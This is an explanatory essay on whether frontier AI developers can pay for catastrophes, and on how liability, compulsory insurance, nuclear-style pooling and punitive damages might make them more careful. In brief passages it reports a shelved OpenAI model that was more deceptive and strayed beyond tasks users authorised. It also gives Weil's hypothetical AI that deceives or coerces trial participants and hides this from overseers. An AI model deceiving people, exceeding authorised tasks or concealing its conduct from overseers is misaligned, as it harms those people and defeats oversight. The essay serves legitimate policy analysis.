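Frontier AI developers have far more money than most of the companies in those studies, so an accident might not bankrupt them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines this question company by company. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a firm that insures AI systems, though the firm did not pay for the research. He had earlier argued that developers took too little care mainly because they could not pay for a catastrophe. By December 2025 he had concluded, to his surprise, that other reasons mattered at least as much.

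### The $20 billion test

A company is judgment-proof only in relation to some amount of harm. For that amount, Trout used the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, because he did not want to guess what an AI catastrophe would cost. The largest policies he found, for airlines and operators of nuclear plants, pay out a few billion dollars. Some companies hold several policies, which together can cover losses in the low tens of billions, and he put the limit at $20 billion.

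That is small beside the whole insurance industry. American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of capital, and Trout estimates that the most they could owe under their policies is $30 trillion to $45 trillion. He based this on annual premiums of about $0.9 trillion and the assumption that a policy costs 2% to 3% of the amount it covers. Insurers can promise far more than they own because they never expect every customer to claim the maximum at once. They cannot count on this with a single huge policy, so they limit what they promise to any one customer.

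Trout then asked which developers could have paid $20 billion in mid-2025. Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could have, since each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions. Small start-ups such as Mistral, with annual revenue of about $30 million, and Cohere, with about $100 million, clearly could not have. Much of their value lay in software and in staff who could leave for a competitor.

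OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. Both were losing money, so they would probably have needed more money from investors after the disaster, and those investors might have pulled out instead. Trout thought xAI was in a stronger position because it had a valuable supercomputer and the backing of Elon Musk, who was worth $374 billion. But limited liability would normally protect Musk's wealth, so it would have helped victims only if he had chosen to pay.

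### The same test in late 2026

The leading start-ups have since become much richer. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion. Your AI Reference (2026), a small news site, reports that Anthropic had already raised $65 billion in the spring and that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $85.7 billion in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

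| Developer | Value in 2025 | Could it have paid $20 billion in 2025? | Value in 2026 | New money in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $60 billion | Probably not without new investors | $1,500 billion | Over $140 billion |
| OpenAI | $300 billion | Unclear | $852 billion | $122 billion |
| xAI | $80 billion | More likely than other start-ups | $250 billion | $86 billion, raised by SpaceX |

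Anthropic has published the most detail, because an American company must file a document called an S-1 before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand in October. The share sale would raise that to about $200 billion, so a $20 billion judgment would take roughly a tenth of its money. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but Mowshowitz explains that this was mostly an accounting effect of its own rising share price.

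OpenAI could probably pay $20 billion too, unless it has already spent most of what it raised. Whether xAI could pay depends on whether SpaceX would support it. A $20 billion judgment would still bankrupt companies the size that Mistral and Cohere were in 2025.

However, Anthropic has already promised much of its money to others. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), about $70 billion of this falls due within a year. Anthropic would earn roughly that much in a year at its third-quarter rate. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) notes that missing some payments could put the company in default on other agreements and cut off its access to its computers. Even a judgment smaller than Anthropic's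 cash could therefore threaten the company.

In a bankruptcy, suppliers whose contracts the company broke would generally share the remaining assets with accident victims. If the company owed victims $1,000 billion and suppliers $500 billion, and the two groups shared $200 billion in proportion to their claims, the victims would collect about $133 billion.

### From $20 billion to extinction

Trout's test shows how much difference commercial insurance could make, but it is little help in judging whether developers could pay for a catastrophe, which might cost far more than $20 billion. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) compares such a catastrophe to Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and to the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic might be able to pay for damage on the scale of Katrina,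 but no developer could cover the cost of a pandemic.

By Trout's 2025 figures, a harm of $1 trillion would exceed the net assets of even the four large technology companies. Their shares were worth more than that, so in theory they could raise the money by selling new ones, but only if investors believed the business was still valuable after causing one of the worst disasters in history.

The survival motive could still make Anthropic careful, because its shareholders would lose up to $1.5 trillion if an accident destroyed it, even though victims might collect less than $200 billion. In the earlier worked example, owners with $1.5 trillion at stake would spend $5.4 billion on care, slightly more than the best level of $4.6 billion for a harm of $1 trillion. (The example uses an invented formula, so it says nothing about what Anthropic actually spends.)

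When the harm is larger, the firm again spends too little on care. For a harm of $16 trillion, the best level of care in the example rises to about $10 billion, while the firm still spends $5.4 billion. Levine (2025) observes in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that after an extinction there would be no humans left to sue, however rich the developer was.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's S-1 supports premise 3, that claimants could collect little in the worst outcomes. The company warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also said its existing policies might be insufficient (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

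Developers probably hold much less insurance than Trout's $20 billion. He thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payout on any one claim. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also promised to cover some losses suffered by others, with no upper limit.

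Companies list almost every conceivable risk in an S-1, partly so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned. Anthropic's warning therefore doesn't show that the company considers such an incident likely, or that it takes less care because insurers might not pay.

Before the filing, the website The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe mainly as a source of lawsuits, regulation and damage to its reputation, because securities law is based on the assumption that the worst an investor can suffer is a financial loss. Anthropic did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly. The company gave more attention to harms that it and its shareholders would survive.

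Some investors also concentrate on those harms. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, said he was far less worried about AI ending humanity than about failures with real financial consequences, according to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026). He may be thinking only about financial losses, or he may consider extinction much less likely.

Anthropic's founders do not have to share their investors' priorities. A share that carries no right to profits gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. An independent trust chooses most of the directors.

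This arrangement could make a company more careful than a profit-seeking one, because the founders control spending on safety but bear only part of its cost. The same votes would also let the founders move faster than shareholders wanted, though, and the duty to balance interests doesn't require any particular level of safety spending.

### Would having more at stake change their behaviour?

Trout doubts the judgment-proof explanation mainly because of a thought experiment. He suspects that neither Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, nor Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for a major accident. He infers that much more than a cap on damages is influencing them.

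He may be right about how they would act, but the judgment-proof model predicts almost the same behaviour. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when Trout wrote. In the worked example, a firm with $300 billion at stake spends $2.2 billion on care. Adding $20 billion to the amount at stake raises this spending by only 6%, and adding $80 billion raises it by about a fifth. (If the firm only turned other assets into cash, its spending would not change.) A small change in behaviour would therefore not show that the cap is unimportant.

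A more informative question is how Altman or Musk would act if their companies had to pay for all the harm, whatever its size. If a developer would then become much more careful, it has been responding to the cap on what it pays; otherwise, it has some other reason for its behavior.

### Other explanations for taking too little care

Trout gives most weight to the race for market share. Developers spend heavily because they expect whichever company first builds a much more capable system to gain an enormous advantage. They will still pay for safety work that attracts customers, such as reducing chatbots' false statements. Work to prevent rare catastrophes attracts few customers, and time spent on it may let a competitor get ahead.

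As evidence that developers neglect catastrophes, Trout cites reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on control of future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey of machine learning researchers, in which 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the survey's description of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, the total stayed about the same, but fewer people chose "much more". Trout reads this as a sign that companies neglect catastrophic risks in particular. However, the argument about uncollectable harm predicts the same neglect, and the survey measured researchers' opinions rather than companies' spending.

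**Commercial survival** is a related motive. OpenAI reportedly lost $5 billion in 2024, and a start-up that falls behind may lose its investors long before it causes a disaster. If this motive explains why developers take little care, they should take more once their funding is secure. Anthropic now has plenty of cash but still needs rapid growth to meet its computing commitments.

If a developer is **overconfident**, making it richer or raising the damages it might owe would help only if that also led it to examine the risk more closely.

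Trout also mentions the **winner's curse**, a term from auctions. When bidders are unsure what something is worth, the one who overestimates it most tends to win and pay too much. Likewise, the first company to release a dangerous AI system may be the one that most underestimated the danger. If each of ten developers has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 40%. This could happen even if all ten cared deeply about everyone's safety and could pay any damages.

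Trout's last explanation is that one company's safety work often benefits its competitors. They can copy published research without paying for it, and they suffer when another company has an accident. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry. When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and embarrassing evidence began to emerge, other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle. An AI developer that ignores harm to its competitors will spend too little on preventing accidents.

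| Explanation | What should make developers more careful? | Should richer developers take more care? |
|---|---|---|
| Uncollectable harm | Having more to lose | Yes, for harms they could at least partly pay for |
| Race for market share | Competitors slowing down too | Not necessarily |
| Commercial survival | Secure funding | Yes |
| Overconfidence | Better evidence of danger | No |
| Winner's curse | Fewer developers, or more shared information | No |
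| Benefits to competitors | Sharing the cost of safety work | Not necessarily |

Nobody has measured how much each developer spends on preventing catastrophes, so we have no good test of whether richer developers take more care. The available evidence does not suggest a large difference. Trout cites a CNBC story about companies putting products ahead of safety, which covers Google and Meta as well as OpenAI. If wealth were the main influence, Google and Meta should have been clearly more careful than OpenAI.

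If the argument is right, developers will take too little care to prevent extinction whether they own $20 billion or $2 trillion, so even a good comparison of richer and poorer developers would not settle whether it holds for extinction. If richer developers turned out to be no more careful, that would be evidence against the cap as an explanation of how developers treat ordinary disasters, but not of how they treat extinction.

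### What developers say about the danger

Leading developers do not claim that the risk is negligible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said others building AI had similar fears, Ya Libnan reported.

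Such statements make simple ignorance an unlikely explanation, though a founder can believe that AI is dangerous and still be too confident in their own company. A founder who believes this also has a strong selfish reason to be careful.

Musk, however, has reasoned like the founder who expects a rival to build the same system anyway. Friedman quotes him as saying that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised it would happen with or without him, and that it was now "pedal to the metal". Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is entering a "turbulent and inevitable" rite of passage. People who think this way may refuse to slow down alone but support a rule that binds everyone.

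Anthropic took roughly that position in June 2026. It suggested that the world might benefit from slower development if companies elsewhere agreed and someone could enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). The condition fits the race explanation, but such an offer commits the company to little while no agreement is in sight. Critics also accuse the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by making them sound dangerously powerful.

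OpenAI reportedly backed Illinois SB 3444, a bill to limit AI developers' liability. If it did, that suggests OpenAI takes the prospect of paying some damages seriously, because a company that expected never to pay would gain nothing from a limit. But the company would benefit only from avoiding damages it could otherwise pay, so its support would not show how much weight it gives to harm beyond its assets.

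### Two decisions to wait

OpenAI and Anthropic have both recently accepted delays for safety reasons. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in tests of alignment (whether an AI system does what its developer intends). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

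OpenAI gave up some sales by holding back a model, though it released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision shows that safety tests can stop a release even when competition is fierce. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers dislike models that deceive them or do things they did not ask for. The case is therefore weaker evidence that developers would take precautions whose only benefit is preventing extinction.

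Anthropic's delay is more relevant because it affected training, before customers had a product to complain about. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the S-1 as showing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. In the same filing, EconoTimes reported, the company had warned investors that delaying models could hurt its competitive position.

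The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic was continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime. The estimate leaves out any reduction in risk from six weeks of work on security and alignment, which may be the larger benefit.

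The delay came twelve days after Anthropic priced its shares. A company that had just raised $81 billion could better afford to wait, as the commercial survival explanation predicts. Its owners also had more to lose from an accident than ever, which matters in the judgment-proof model. Its founders may simply have wanted to protect people. Better security and alignment would make both ordinary accidents and extinction less likely, so a company that cared only about damages it could be made to pay might have made the same decision.

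## Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

A government can try to raise the amount a developer could lose without knowing why the developer takes the care it does. It can require the developer to insure against the harm it might do, or to hold enough assets to pay for that harm itself. Governments already impose such requirements on drivers, banks and companies that transport hazardous waste.

Insurance can add to liability but cannot replace it, because a developer that owes nothing for an accident has no liability to insure. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025) on a draft California report about frontier AI warn that insurance probably won't work without liability.

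### Why companies that cannot pay do not insure

In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 faces a possible liability of $100,000. Full insurance would pay victims the whole $100,000, but an uninsured person could pay only $30,000, so seven-tenths of the premium does not benefit the person buying the insurance. If the chance of an accident is 10% and the insurer charges only what it expects to pay out, the premium is $10,000, while the person's expected loss without insurance is $3,000.

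Even someone who dislikes risk may decline insurance. Shavell found that a risk-averse injurer buys no cover below a certain level of assets and full cover above it. If satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth, a common way to model a moderate dislike of risk, that level is about $52,600 in this example.

Many large companies buy liability insurance, partly because insurers also handle claims and advise on preventing losses. But those services give a company no reason to insure against harm far beyond its assets.

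### When a mandate improves care

Compulsory insurance replaces a possible future loss with a premium due now. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell imagines a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, they must pay a $5,000 premium whether or not there is an accident. They will then give up an activity worth only $3,000 to them, which is the right decision because its expected harm is $10,000.

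Whether the person also becomes more careful depends on the insurer. A precaution that cuts the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 to the uninsured person. With $500,000 of cover, it also saves $500 in premiums if the insurer notices the precaution and bases the premium on the customer's own risk (a risk-priced premium).

An insurer that cannot see how careful a customer is cannot offer this discount, and its policy may make the customer less careful because someone else now bears the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. A person with $200,000 who might owe $100,000 could lose all $100,000 without insurance, but only $20,000 if a policy covers the other $80,000.

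That effect disappears when the harm is large enough. If the same person might owe $1 million and has $500,000 of cover, an accident takes everything they own with or without the policy. Shavell points out that the premium still matters a little, because after paying $30,000 for the policy, the person has $170,000 left to lose instead of $200,000.

Badly priced insurance does little to weaken a developer's incentive to prevent catastrophes that would ruin it anyway. It does more harm when the developer could have paid for the accident itself. A firm with $200 billion and a $20 billion policy would have almost no financial reason to prevent a $10 billion accident if its premium stayed the same however it behaved.

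Insurers can check some precautions more easily than others. Shavell contrasts a safety device, which an insurer can inspect cheaply, with the training of a nuclear plant's operators, which it may be unable to judge. An AI insurer could confirm that a developer had bought hardware to protect its models from theft, but would find it harder to tell whether staff took a worrying test result seriously.

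### How much $20 billion of cover would add

In the earlier worked example, an accident would do $1,000 billion of harm and the firm has $200 billion in assets. If it must buy cover of c, and the insurer observes its care and charges exactly what it expects to pay out, the firm minimises

x + p(x)(y + c)

The table shows the result for several amounts of cover, in billions of dollars.

| Cover | Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Premium |
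|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 1% | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.99% | 9.9 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 1.58 | 0.91% | 9.1 | 0.18 |
| 800 | 4.61 | 0.2% | 2 | 1.6 |

Trout thinks insurers could sell one company at most about $20 billion of cover. A policy of that size raises the firm's spending on care from $1.4 billion to $1.6 billion and cuts the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.9%. The extra $0.2 billion of care prevents $0.9 billion of expected harm, so the policy is worth having. But the best level of care costs $4.6 billion, and the firm would choose it only if it had $800 billion of cover. The firm could easily afford the $1.6 billion premium for that much cover, but it could not find an insurer to sell it.

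If the insurer could not observe how much care the firm took, the $20 billion policy would reduce the firm's spending on care by about $2 million, because the premium would leave the firm with slightly less to lose.

Insurance is far more effective for a small company that might cause a smaller disaster. Take a start-up with $1 billion and a 2% chance of doing $20 billion of harm. Without insurance, its expected loss is $20 million. Full cover would cost $400 million, equal to the entire expected harm, so the start-up would have a strong reason to reduce the risk or drop the project. Trout similarly concludes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers should reliably correct the judgment-proof problem among smaller developers but can do little about it among the largest.

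No amount of cover helps against extinction, because an insurer that would never have to pay has no reason to charge for the risk.

### Minimum assets

A government could instead bar companies from a dangerous activity unless they hold a minimum amount of assets. This would keep out the poorest companies, which would take the least care and have the least reason to avoid the activity. It would not change how much care companies take if they already qualify. A $20 billion minimum would exclude small start-ups, but the firm with $200 billion would still spend $1.4 billion on care.

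A minimum asset requirement would also exclude some companies that ought to operate. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10% chance of doing harm of 100, however careful people are. A third of people would gain 15 from it and the rest would gain 5. Only those who gain 15 should go ahead, since the expected harm is 10. But anyone with assets below 50 expects to lose less than 5, so they will go ahead even if they gain only 5. A government that cannot observe people's gains does best to require assets of 50. This stops the projects that would gain only 5, but it also stops people with less than 50 who would gain 15. Compulsory insurance for the full harm works better here. It costs 10, so only people who gain 15 will buy it, and anyone with assets of at least 10 can afford it.

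A minimum asset rule can work better than compulsory insurance when care matters and insurers cannot observe it. Suppose a precaution costs 2.49 and cuts the chance of the same harm from 15% to 10%. An uninsured person with assets of 50 would take it because it saves them 2.50 on average, slightly more than it costs. Shavell shows that an insurance requirement high enough to keep out poorer people would leave this person with about 46 after the premium. The precaution would then save them no more than 2.32, so they would stop taking it.

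Shavell also found that the required assets should always be lower than the harm. A person who could pay for nearly all of the harm behaves almost as they should, so society loses little by letting them take part. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals When Harm Is Endogenous*, assumed instead that care reduces the size of the harm, not its likelihood, and found that banning all judgment-proof people from the activity could then be best. This may be because injurers facing insolvency spend nothing on limiting the damage, as Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest found.

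For the largest AI catastrophes, that rule would shut down every developer, because none could pay for harm on the scale of a pandemic. It would no longer separate safe companies from unsafe ones, and whether to adopt it would depend on whether frontier AI was worth the risk.

Shavell says companies can often borrow against future profits to pay an insurance premium, so compulsory insurance need not keep a good business out of the market. This favours insurance over minimum asset rules, at least for harm to outsiders. He adds that neither requirement does much good when the victims are the company's own customers, who can refuse to buy a product they know is dangerous.

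### Insurers are excluding AI

A mandate works only if insurers will sell the coverage, and many are moving away from AI. Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so they might have covered an AI accident by default. The Insurance Services Office writes the standard wording that many American insurers use. In January 2026, according to the law firm Fenwick, it introduced an exclusion for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code.

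The newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence describes two of the new forms. One removes cover for injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, when they arise from generative AI. The other does the same for harm from a company's products and completed work. Both are optional for insurers. The insurer WR Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It removes cover for any claim that arises from anyone's use or development of AI.

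Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers also asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from general liability policies. Regulators approved more than 80% of these requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insurers that get permission may not use it, though. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Other insurers have begun to sell separate policies for AI failures, but the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re expects the gap between the risks and the available cover to widen.

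These changes mainly affect ordinary businesses that use AI. They remove little catastrophe cover from frontier developers, whose policies probably already excluded the worst events. But they show how insurers respond to a risk they cannot price. Most have limited what they might have to pay instead of sending in engineers to find out which systems are safe.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wants to reverse the retreat. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, makes four proposals:

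- a database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology
- a working group of state insurance regulators
- licensed organisations to verify AI systems
- a government backstop, introduced in stages and modelled on American nuclear insurance

The database and the verifiers would help insurers tell careful companies from careless ones, which could lead companies to take more care. But Allen aims to speed up the use of AI, and cheaper insurance without better pricing would mostly increase the amount of AI activity.

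### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout thinks that whether a mandate achieves anything depends on its details. He first describes a bad one, under which many companies that build or use AI must carry perhaps $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. Insurers would compete for this business and mostly wait to learn from claims what to charge. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. Google and Microsoft could meet the requirement through "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and so have little power to discipline it.

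His preferred mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophic risks, such as attacks with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover. The insurer would need a strong credit rating and could not be a captive owned by the developer. Because an insurer would have few customers and each could bring a large claim, it would have to study each developer's systems in advance rather than wait for claims.

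Insurers would probably refuse to sell such policies at first. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few of them to offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the amount insured, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber policies. Above $500 million, he thinks the market would probably fail.

Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear plant operators have done. The mutual would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers to assess risks. If developers failed to agree, the government could threaten to make existing insurers cover them jointly, at a higher price. Either way, a single specialised insurer would probably dominate. He considers that an advantage because the insurer would not have to undercut rivals and would keep more of the benefit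 of any safety research it paid for.

In the worked example, $2 billion of insurance priced according to risk raises spending on care by only $20 million. Trout expects the insurer to help mainly by spotting dangers that overconfident founders miss and by paying for research that no developer would fund alone, so his case does not depend on that increase. He works for an AI insurance company, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject, although a mutual owned by developers would not obviously bring his employer customers.

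A high premium would encourage a developer to take more care only to the extent that safer conduct lowered the premium. If the developer paid $200 million a year for $2 billion of cover regardless of its conduct, it would treat the premium as a licence fee.

The mutual's members would have a reason to inspect one another because they would share losses. But they also compete fiercely and might not want a rival's engineers examining unreleased models. Trout himself observes that a monopoly insurer might oppose a customer's efforts to raise the industry's standard of care, because a higher standard would make its other customers easier to sue.

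At the end of 2025, Trout listed a forthcoming paper by Weil, *Overcoming Judgment-Proofness*, on the law and economics of insuring AI risk.

### The record of cyber insurance

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025), law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff say they think insurers are unlikely to make AI safer. They base this on what happened when American companies began to insure themselves against data breaches and hacking. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand that market. Officials hoped insurers would learn which defences worked and reward customers for using them, much as fire insurers do with sprinklers.

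The cyber insurance market grew, but most insurers still set premiums by a customer's revenue and industry. They assess security through long questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers also did not foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

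Competition discouraged closer inspection, because customers could move to an insurer that asked fewer questions. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers often focused on limiting customers' liability instead of their risk. After an attack, lawyers supplied by the insurer sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which defences had failed, in case victims used the record in court. That also deprived insurers of the data they needed.

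Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still for insurers, because companies don't have to report most incidents, the systems change quickly, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. They would rather governments require audits and incident reports now, which might in time give insurers information they can use.

Cyber insurers have had some success in improving security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits their caution with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. A memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, found that insurers' checks on new customers were beginning to measurably improve security. According to a later FDD comment (2026), however, insurers had not used their ability to refuse claims from customers who failed to take the precautions they promised, either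 because they feared losing business or because they feared losing in court.

Trout replies that an insurer can make safeguards a condition of cover even if it cannot price them. He adds that a premium based on a company's size would still discourage the company from deploying AI too widely. In the worked example, the premium has little effect of this kind. The firm with $200 billion takes on any project worth more than $3.4 billion to it. An unpriced $20 billion policy would raise that threshold only to $3.6 billion, while the project costs society $11.4 billion.

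The comparison with cyber insurance counts most strongly against a broad mandate, which Trout also rejects. A cyber insurer with thousands of customers cannot examine each one's network, but a mutual with five members could examine all five, and they could not leave for a less demanding insurer. His design does not solve the shortage of data, because an insurer of AI catastrophes would have no claims to learn from until a catastrophe occurred. Cyber insurers struggled to tell which defences worked even with thousands of claims.

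### The American nuclear scheme

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposed nuclear power as the model and argued that frontier AI developers should have limited, strict and exclusive liability, with compulsory insurance. Exclusive liability means victims can claim only from the developer, not from its suppliers or customers.

Congress created the American version in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, to encourage private investment in nuclear power. The act funds compensation for a reactor accident in layers. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises Congress.

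| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| First | The site's private insurance | $0.5 billion |
| Second | Owners of all 95 reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | $0.75 billion |
| Anything above $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress approves payment | No fixed amount |

For the first layer, the law requires the most cover that private insurers offer at a reasonable cost, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NRC Issues Final Rule to Increase Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability*. That was once $375 million per site. It rose from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society, which adds that the government adjusts the second layer for inflation every five years.

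Reactor owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident does more than $500 million of damage, and then each pays a "retrospective premium". Under the formula in the eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations, each reactor's share of the excess depends only on its maximum premium as a fraction of all reactors' maximum premiums combined, not on its safety record.

If an accident does $5.5 billion of damage, the private insurer pays the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors split the remaining $5 billion equally, at about $53 million per reactor. The owner of the reactor that failed pays the same as the owner of the safest reactor, about 1% of the $5 billion. This flat charge gives owners hardly any reason to take care.

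Other parts of the scheme may encourage care. The private insurer can in principle charge a riskier site more for the first $500 million of coverage. An owner whose reactor melts down also loses the reactor. Owners have a reason to press careless ones to improve, because they would all have to help pay for another owner's accident. Trout hopes the members of an AI mutual would do the same. But the government also licenses and inspects reactors, so it is impossible to tell from the industry's safety record how much the insurance contributed.

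The liability cap would be the most troubling part to apply to AI developers. In the worked example, a firm that could lose no more than $16.3 billion would spend nothing on care, while the firm with $200 billion at stake spends $1.4 billion. A real developer could also lose its business, so the cap would reduce its care by less. Trout argues that a high enough cap does little harm, because beyond some level of damages, more liability probably does little to increase companies' safety efforts. If he is right, insuring developers beyond that level would also do little to improve their care.

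There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors. Five developers that each promised $158 million would provide $0.8 billion. To match the reactors' $15 billion, each would have to promise $3 billion, and a disaster at one might frighten investors away from all five just as the payments fell due. Because the companies would pay only after the accident, victims would be compensated only if the surviving companies were solvent and a government could still collect from them.

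## Charging for the risk before the catastrophe

The owners of American nuclear reactors pay for a large accident after it happens, when some may no longer be able to. A government could instead charge AI developers for the risk of a catastrophe beforehand, while the companies are solvent and the courts are open. Weil would do this through lawsuits over smaller accidents. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a fee that developers would pay whenever they train a powerful model.

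### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil imagines a company that uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from the trial's overseers. The drug makes 100 participants ill, causing each $100,000 of harm. Weil counts this as a near miss because the company could not have been confident that such a system would do nothing worse.

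Suppose 100 victims are each owed $100,000 in ordinary damages, for a total of $10 million. Suppose the court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which makes the expected uncollectable harm $2 billion. Weil would make the company pay that $2 billion now as punitive damages, adding $20 million to each victim's award.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also by Weil, gives a formula for one victim's punitive damages, S:

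S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the uncollectable harm that the company should have expected when it trained or deployed the system. CP is the victim's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm that the company should have expected. A victim whose compensation equals 1% of CT therefore starts with 1% of N.

EP and EA adjust the victim's share according to how much preventing the small harm would also have helped prevent the large one. If precautions that halve this kind of injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they would reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of these values across all the injuries.

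Suppose half the participants fell ill because the system deceived them and half because it miscalculated their doses. Stopping the system from deceiving people might greatly reduce the risk of a catastrophe, while correcting its dose calculations would hardly affect that risk. If EP is 0.9 for the deceived participants and 0.1 for the others, the average is 0.5. Each deceived participant then receives $36 million in punitive damages, and each of the others receives $4 million.

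The total is still $2 billion, because the formula compares each injury with the average and so affects only how the award is divided among the victims. The company would owe just as much if every injury were only weakly connected to the catastrophe, so a court would first have to decide whether the connection was strong enough to justify any punitive damages.

### How large the award must be

To estimate N, Weil suggests that experts test for specific ways the system could cause a disaster. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system can do it and the chance that it would if it could. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system can disable a country's power grid, and a 5% chance that it would if it could. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the expected harm is 0.5% of that, or $5 billion. Adding up these estimates gives a minimum for N, since the experts may have missed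 some ways.

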